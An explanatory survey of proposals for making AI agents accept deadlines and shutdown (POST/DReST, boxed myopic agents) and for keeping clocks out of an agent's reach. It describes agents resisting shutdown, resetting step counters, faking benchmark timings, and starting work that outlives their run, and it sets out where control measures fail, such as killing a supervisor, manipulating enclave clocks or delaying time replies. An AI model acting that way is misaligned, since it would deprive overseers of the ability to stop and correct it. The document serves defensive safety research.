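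None of this makes the agent certain that it has nothing left to earn. The bound of 500,000 is a sum over infinitely many steps, so even an agent that earned the full 5,000 at every step would be about 22 short of it after 1,000 steps. If the total is capped instead, the agent could reach the cap but might doubt the record of its total. If the record shows 500,000 and there is a 1% chance that it is at least 5,000 too high, one more step at full output has an expected value of 0.01 × 5,000 = 50. By the rule for acting under doubt, the agent should continue unless it would lose more than 50 by taking the step.

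### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Elliott Thornley's proposal does not require the designer to work out what continuing is worth. *The shutdown problem*, an early statement of the proposal, begins by noting that it is hard to deprive agents of every means of resisting shutdown, because text channels, web browsers and robot limbs are also useful for ordinary work. Thornley therefore looks for preferences that would leave an agent with no motive to resist.

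The condition is called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is one possible course of a run. The agent prefers 1,000 points to 950 if both runs last 1,000 steps, but it has no preference between a run of 1,000 steps and one of 2,000, however many points each brings. Adding a point to one of two runs of different lengths therefore doesn't make the agent prefer it. Under utility indifference, an agent that is exactly indifferent between two runs will choose whichever one gets an extra point, so the compensation has to be accurate.

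Real agents are uncertain how long a run will last. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proves that POST and some further conditions imply a principle he calls Neutrality+. An agent that follows it maximises expected utility but ignores how likely each run length is. In the reset example, suppose there is a small chance that the run will continue to step 2,000 anyway, and that a reset might fail:

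| Action | Points if the run ends at 1,000 | Points if it ends at 2,000 | Chance that it ends at 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the counter alone | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1% |
| Try to reset it | 950 | 1,950 | 99% |

An ordinary agent expects 1,010 points if it leaves the counter alone and 1,940 if it tries to reset it. An agent that follows Neutrality+ ignores the last column, so it leaves the counter alone, because trying to reset it loses 50 points at either run length. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* describes this as not spending resources to shift probability between run lengths, and claims only that POST would "plausibly" have this effect.

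The reasoning requires both run lengths to be possible whichever action the agent takes. If the run always ended at 1,000 without a reset and always at 2,000 with one, the agent would have no preference between resetting and not resetting, and might do either.

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) introduced Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST), which trains an agent to choose at random between run lengths. The reward is smaller when the agent chooses a length it has already chosen in the same series of runs. In a simplified version, the agent makes two runs and can earn 1 point in each by collecting all the coins available in a run of that length. If the second run is as long as the first, it can earn only 0.9 points. An agent that always chooses the same length therefore earns 1.9. The agent can't tell which run it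 is on, so it can't alternate. Like the absent-minded driver, it does best by choosing at random, and picking the length by coin toss earns it 1.95 on average.

Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents in gridworlds, small simulated mazes where an agent collects coins and can make its run longer by pressing a button. They measured usefulness, the share of the available coins that the agent collects given the length of its run, and neutrality, how evenly it chooses between lengths. Neutrality is calculated as $-\sum p \log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability of each length. With two lengths, an even split scores 1, a 90–10 split scores about 0.47, and always choosing the same length scores 0. The agents learned to be both useful and neutral.

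In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the tests to larger neural networks and language models. According to their online summary of the same title, DReST agents scored 11% higher on usefulness than conventionally trained agents with one learning algorithm and 18% higher with another. They then put language models in a situation unlike their training, where a model could give something up to influence when shutdown happened.

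| Model | Average probability of influencing shutdown, before and after | Prompts where influencing it was the likeliest choice, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.62 → 0.30 | 59% → 1% |
| Llama | 0.42 → 0.23 | 53% → 0% |

The last column makes the training look more successful than it was, because an option that a model picks 30% of the time on every prompt may never be its most likely choice. An agent that follows Neutrality+ would never give anything up to influence shutdown, so these models had learned only part of the intended behaviour. The results are early evidence that the training carries over to new situations, but a deadline would need models to choose such options much less often.

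Applying POST to clocks also requires a way to measure the length of a run. If the designer uses the counter for this during training, a run in which the agent resets the counter from 1,000 to zero and continues to 1,000 again may be recorded as an ordinary 1,000-step run. The agent would then compare 1,950 points with 1,000 at the same recorded length and prefer to reset. The designer therefore needs a reliable measure of length during training, even if the agent doesn't need one afterwards.

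In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, David Thorstad objects that neutral agents give up too much. Suppose a short run offers 1 coin and a long one offers 100. A neutral agent that collects everything available gets the maximum usefulness score, but it chooses each length half the time and so averages 50.5 coins. An ordinary agent would press the button and collect 100. The loss grows without limit as the long run becomes more valuable. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a tax dodger who reasons that he will be better off not paying whether or not he goes to jail, and so overlooks that his choice affects whether he goes. He notes that Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary idea.

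This objection matters less for a deadline, because the designer has already decided that the agent should not extend its run to earn more, but it matters more if the agent should ask for an extension when something goes wrong.

Ignoring the probabilities of run lengths can also lead to poor decisions when the agent is almost sure how long it has. Suppose a change of plan gains 10 points if the run ends at step 1,000 and loses 20 if it lasts until step 2,000. An agent that is 99% sure the run will end at step 1,000 should expect to gain 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.7 points. If it gives the two lengths equal weight, it calculates an average loss of 5 points and rejects the change. A small doubt about the deadline could affect this agent more than one that uses the probabilities. POST also doesn't stop the agent from rechecking its paperclips until the run ends, because among runs of the same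 length the agent prefers the one most likely to succeed.

### Ending the episode at the door

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) combines a short-sighted objective with a physical barrier. Its boxed myopic agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Each episode has a fixed number of steps, and the agent maximises reward only for the current episode. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn a reward of 0.

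The agent can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving. By then, the agent has already received all the reward it maximizes, so taking over a wire factory would gain it nothing. It might write instructions for making 32 paperclips, but it would have no reason to check the finished paperclips, because they can't affect its score.

The agent also has to believe that changing the clock gains nothing. Michael Cohen and colleagues consider an agent unsure whether its reward is the number the operator typed or the number stored in the computer's memory. Both possibilities fit everything the agent has observed, as long as nobody has tampered with the memory before. If it believes the reward is the stored number, the agent might trick the operator into starting some process outside that later changes the memory.

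They make the agent favour models of the world that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A model in which the agent's actions affect the current episode's reward through the outside world should need more memory than one that only tracks the room. The agent multiplies a model's initial weight by a factor $\beta$, below 1, for each unit of memory the model needs. If $\beta$ is 0.5, ten extra units divide the weight by 1,024.

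The main safety theorem concerns "benign" models, in which the reward does not depend on outside events that the agent caused during the same episode. As the memory penalty grows, the probability that the agent eventually plans only with benign models approaches 1. The proof assumes that the agent's initial set of models includes a true one, that sufficiently accurate models that are not benign need more memory than the true one, and that nobody has tampered with the computer. Cohen and colleagues support the memory assumption only with a rough check, which found that successful learning programs used more memory in larger simulated environments.

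The theorem doesn't establish when the agent becomes safe. Cohen and colleagues expect it to learn early on, before it knows enough to make elaborate plans, that an open door means no more reward, but they don't prove this. The algorithm also needs far too much computation to run, because it has to consider a vast number of models of the whole world.

For a deadline, the assumption about the computer matters most, because the computer counts the steps. The theorem rules out a reason to seek power outside the room, but it assumes that the step counter is safe. Inside the room, the agent may also care when the episode ends. If it earns 0.8 points per step and the operator opens the door with 40 steps left, it loses 32 points, so it has a reason to keep the operator there until the time limit. Cohen and colleagues consider whether it might threaten the operator with harm outside, but they think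 this would not be extremely dangerous, because the operator could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving.

The design does handle doubt arising from improbable models unusually well, because when the agent plans for itself, it uses only the single most probable model. If the episode's rewards are final in that model, an alternative with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has no effect on the agent's plans, however much reward it predicts. An agent that maximised expected utility over all its models would still give the alternative some weight. Uncertainty within the chosen model still counts, so if that model includes an unreliable clock, the agent will take the possible error into account.

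| Proposal | Does changing the clock still gain anything? | Does doubt still keep the agent working? |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the future by the present reward function | Editing the deadline gains nothing, but changing the counter's reading does | Yes, including when beliefs about the time replace the reading |
| Leave the timer out of the plan | No direct gain, though indirect reasons remain | No, as long as the timer stops the agent by force |
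| Compensate the agent for stopping | No, if the compensation is exact, but the agent won't repair a broken signal | Yes, if the agent has to stop itself |
| Cap the reward | Less from false counts, but a cap per step still rewards extra steps | Yes |
| Prefer only between runs of the same length | No, if training measures length correctly and both lengths are always possible | Yes, until the run ends |
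| Seal the agent in a room and reward one episode | Nothing from outside the room, but the proof assumes a safe step counter | Not from less probable models, but uncertainty within the chosen model still counts |

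## How can a clock be kept out of an agent's reach?

Several proposals above work only if the agent cannot change its step counter or the timer that stops it. Engineers already protect clocks from faults and dishonest users, and most of their methods could also protect an agent's deadline.

### A timer outside the container

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko used the simplest safeguard, a supervising process that runs a monotonic timer outside the agent's container. The timer would keep counting even if an agent with full control of its container changed the displayed date or deleted every file there. Setting back the host computer's time-of-day clock would not affect it either. In their tests, 41 runs reached the supervisor's hidden cutoff.

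This protection fails if the agent escapes the container, because it could then stop the supervisor and nothing would end the run. The supervisor also has to stop the container itself, because a program that the agent started in the background can continue after the agent's session closes. The choice of clock matters too, because Linux's standard monotonic clock does not advance while the computer is asleep.

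### A stop that needs no cooperation

A hardware watchdog timer resets the processor unless software restarts its countdown in time. Engineers use watchdogs in cars and other machines to recover from frozen programs. An ordinary watchdog doesn't enforce a deadline, because a working program can keep restarting the countdown forever. To enforce a deadline of 17:00, the designer can let only the supervisor restart the countdown and program the supervisor to stop at that time. If the agent killed the supervisor earlier, the countdown would run out and the reset would end the agent's run before the deadline.

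An agent that had taken over the operating system might restart the countdown. Running the countdown on a separate microcontroller that accepts no commands from the main processor would prevent this. But if the machine is reset when the countdown ends, a startup script may resume the agent from its saved state. The record that time has run out therefore has to survive the reset.

If the agent's model runs on a company's servers, those servers can refuse new requests after the deadline. The agent then cannot choose any further actions, whatever it has done to its own machine. Programs it has already started may keep running.

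Watchdogs and expiring access avoid the main weakness of an end signal, which is that an agent can block it. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, applies the same idea to stolen AI chips. Nobody can reliably send an "off" message to a shielded chip in an unknown place, so each chip would stop unless it had recently received permission to continue. An agent that blocked messages would shorten the run, and it would have to forge permission to lengthen it.

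### Several clocks

A designer can also use several clocks and end the run when the first one expires. Suppose each clock independently has a 1% chance of running slow and a 1% chance of running fast. The following figures are an original calculation.

| When the run ends | Chance of ending late | Chance of ending early |
|---|---|---|
| When a single clock expires | 1% | 1% |
| When the first of three expires | 0.0001% | 3% |
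| When the second of three expires | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Ending the run when the first of three clocks expires makes a late finish very unlikely but triples the chance of an early one. This is usually worthwhile when the aim is to limit what an agent can do. An agent rewarded at every step would have to slow all three clocks to gain time, while an agent penalized at every step could end its run early by speeding up any one of them.

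The clocks should also measure different things. When the wire-bending machine stalled for ten minutes, the step counter stopped, but a clock set to end the run at 17:00 would have done so on time. As with the agent's own clocks, extra copies of one faulty source add almost nothing.

Disagreement between clocks can reveal tampering. *Aurora* (2018), a system that gives protected programs direct access to several hardware timers, treats any reading that runs backwards as an attack. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, suggests comparing several meters on a chip and says a mismatch must have a consequence, such as cancelling the chip's remaining allowance. Otherwise, an attacker could keep trying until the readings matched.

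### Authenticated time from the network

A monotonic timer can measure an hour, but enforcing a 17:00 deadline also requires a source for the time of day. Computers usually get this through the Network Time Protocol. Without authentication, anyone who controls the connection can send a false reply.

Franke, Sibold and colleagues, in *Network Time Security for the Network Time Protocol*, set out a standard way for a client to reject time replies that somebody has forged, altered or recorded earlier. The client first makes an encrypted connection to a key server and checks its certificate. It then receives secret keys and a supply of cookies, which are encrypted tokens that let the time server recognise those keys. Each request for the time carries a cookie, and the reply carries a tag that only a holder of the keys could have made.

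Authentication does not stop an attacker from delaying a genuine reply. The client estimates how far its clock is from the server's with

$$\theta = \frac{(T_2 - T_1) + (T_3 - T_4)}{2},$$

where $T_1$ is when the request leaves, $T_2$ when it reaches the server, $T_3$ when the reply leaves and $T_4$ when it reaches the client. The formula assumes that both journeys take equally long. Suppose the clocks agree, each journey takes 10 milliseconds and the server replies at once. The four times are 0, 10, 10 and 20, and the estimate is correctly zero. If an attacker holds the reply for another 800 milliseconds, $T_4$ becomes 820 and the estimate becomes −400. The client then sets its clock back by 0.4 seconds.

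The error cannot exceed half the round trip. Clients normally reject a server if the round trip takes more than a second, which limits the error to half a second. Repeating the same delay does not increase the error, because each estimate is a new comparison of the client's clock with the server's. This attack is therefore harmless for a paperclip order due at 17:00.

A client needs to know the date to tell whether the key server's certificate has expired, but it may be contacting the server to learn the date. Franke and colleagues recommend that clients regularly save the time and reject any certificate that expired before the last saved time.

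All of this protects the time message on its way to the computer. An agent with administrator rights on that computer can still change the clock after the message arrives.

### Why an enclave cannot believe its host's clock

Some processors can protect a program from everything else on the computer, including the operating system, by running it in an area called an enclave. A supervisor inside an enclave could keep its rules and counters intact even if an agent took over the rest of the machine. However, the supervisor's clock is usually outside the enclave.

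*TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2025) describes how enclaves get the time in SGX, Intel's enclave technology. In the first version, an enclave had to ask unprotected software, which could give any answer. In the second, the enclave can read the processor's time counter directly. But the operating system can still interrupt the enclave, change the counter and let it resume. It can also pause the enclave just after a correct reading, so that the reading is out of date when the enclave uses it.

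A separate security chip, called a trusted platform module, can supply the time instead, but this takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds. An attacker can also misconfigure the chip to run up to 32.5% fast or slow. If it ran 32.5% slow, a one-hour timer would expire after about 89 minutes.

In *Triad*, Fernandez, Brito and Fetzer (2023) proposed that enclaves on several machines keep time together. After an interruption, an enclave could take a new time from one of the others. But enclaves adopted whichever clock was furthest ahead, so one fast clock could move the rest forward.

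TriHaRd lets enclaves check one another's clocks but not reset them. An enclave gives out the time only if its clock agrees with an outside time server and with enough of the other enclaves, which must also agree with it. It repeats the check after every interruption, and after 1.5 seconds without one. The design tolerates attackers who control fewer than half of the machines.

Bettinger and colleagues attacked one of three enclaves in each system. In Triad, they slowed its clock by 93 milliseconds per second. In TriHaRd, the error stayed within 0.13 milliseconds, but the attacked enclave could provide timestamps only 60% of the time, compared with 99.98% for the enclaves that weren't attacked. They ran these tests on a single server and simulated the attacker's changes inside the enclave's code.

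Their analysis assumes that the attacker wants the time service to stay available, but an agent trying to escape a deadline might prefer the service to fail. A supervisor waiting for the next reading would then never learn that the deadline had passed, so it should treat a missing reading as an expired deadline. This is not enough if the agent controls the operating system, because the agent could stop the supervisor from running. In that case, the supervisor would have to grant short-lived permissions that another machine enforces.

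Newer processors can protect a whole virtual machine and its time counter. Intel's TDX, for example, detects when the host has shifted the counter and raises an error. But this puts far more software inside the protected area, and any of it could contain a flaw. In another design, described in *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026), enclaves can read the time register, but any firmware with the highest privileges can change it.

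### Licences that expire on the chip

The AI chip itself could also enforce a limit. In Petrie's 2024 design, a regulator signs a licence for one chip and a fixed number of clock cycles. The chip counts down as it works and halts at zero until it receives another licence. Petrie's example allows $10^{15}$ cycles, which would last about 7.7 days on a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second.

The later design would spread thousands of small security blocks across each chip, each controlling an operation the chip needs. Their allowances start at zero when the power comes on, so restarting the chip gives an agent no extra time. Each licence request contains a new random number, so nobody can reuse an old licence. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of the area of NVIDIA's H100 chip.

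These licences count work rather than calendar time, so a chip that sits idle keeps its allowance. Petrie notes that owners could stockpile licences. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), another proposal for controls on AI chips, therefore calls for a real-time clock on the chip, protected against tampering.

Licences are also poorly suited to ending one agent's run, because a chip may serve many users at once. They are meant to let governments stop the unauthorised use of chips, and they are not ready for that either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates on-chip metering as still needing research and development, and cites estimates of 18 months to four years to develop it and another four years to deploy it widely. Existing chips count their operations, but engineers designed those counters to find faults, and firmware can access them.

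### Timing programs that may cheat

Benchmarks that score speed have to run the timer close to the code it measures, because starting a separate program to do the timing can take far longer than the code itself. One example in SOL-ExecBench, NVIDIA's kernel benchmark, could in theory finish in 0.06 milliseconds. After agents learned to fake their times, Lin et al. and Li et al. added checks around the timer.

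| Check | What it catches | What might still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the memory addresses of the timing functions before and after the run | A program that replaces a timing function | A replacement that the program reverses before the second check |
| Wait for all GPU work before stopping the timer | Work hidden in another queue | Work postponed until someone reads the answer |
| Require an ordinary, completed output | An empty placeholder | An answer stored earlier |
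| Move the inputs in memory before every timed run | Stored answers filed by memory address | Stored answers filed by the input's contents |

Lin and colleagues also run each submission in its own process, so that it cannot interfere with later ones, and have a language model check the code for suspicious patterns. Some submissions contained precompiled machine code, which a reviewer cannot read as source code. The checks also stop submissions from using the extra GPU queues, and may put some legitimate programs that need a lot of memory at a disadvantage.

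Li and colleagues also limited how much reward a model could get from a faked speedup during training. They measured how many standard deviations each reward was from the average and capped that distance at 1.5. If the average speedup were 1.2 times and the standard deviation 0.4, a false speedup of 18 times would get no more reward than a real one of 1.8 times. A separate model examined any sudden jump in reward and compared the code with the three most similar cases in a database of past tricks. The cap helps even against tricks that nobody has seen before, but a model can still learn a trick that gets the maximum reward.

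### Should the agent see a clock?

An agent does not need to see the timer that stops it, but it may work better if it knows the time. A clock reading of 17:10 removes most of an agent's doubt about a 17:00 deadline, and a countdown helped negotiating agents reach far more deals. An agent that knows when it will be stopped can also save its files and avoid starting a change it cannot finish. If the timer stops it halfway through updating a database, the result may be worse than if it had never started.

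The case against letting an agent know the time is that it can adapt its conduct to the time left. The hopping robot's dive at the end of its run is one example. An agent that knew it had one minute left might also skip a safety check whose benefit would come later. Tampering with a counter benefits the agent most near the end, so an agent that knows the time also knows when to try it. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko call control over one's own timing "dual-use" for this reason.

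Hiding the time is difficult, however, because agents can work it out from other clues. A random ending would hide the deadline more reliably. If every step had a 0.1% chance of being the last, an agent would always expect about 1,000 more steps and could never tell that the end was near. But about 37% of runs would last longer than 1,000 steps, and 5% longer than 3,000. A cap at 3,000 steps would limit how long runs last, but in the few runs that approached it, the agent could again tell that the end was near.

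A late warning is another compromise. If resetting the counter takes 50 steps, a warning 20 steps before the end gives the agent time to save its work but not to complete a reset.

For most work, showing the agent a clock seems better, as long as the agent can't reach the timer that ends the run. Some of the evidence that a clock helps comes from tests of language-model agents, while the evidence of bad conduct near the end of a run comes mainly from small reinforcement-learning agents whose rewards stopped when the run did. Designers could test for such conduct by running the same tasks with and without a visible clock and comparing what the agent does in its last few minutes.

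### What continues after the run ends

A secure clock can stop the agent on time, but it does not change the agent's objective. If the paperclip agent also values paperclips made after 17:00, being stopped then gives it a reason to set up production that will continue without it. It could order more wire, hire a contractor, schedule a program on another computer or give instructions to a second agent.

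To limit these effects, the designer has to control what the agent can start as well as how long it runs. The agent's passwords and payment accounts can expire when its run ends, and a person can approve orders before they go out. Shutting down the container stops only the programs still inside it, and nobody can take back an email that its recipient has already acted on.
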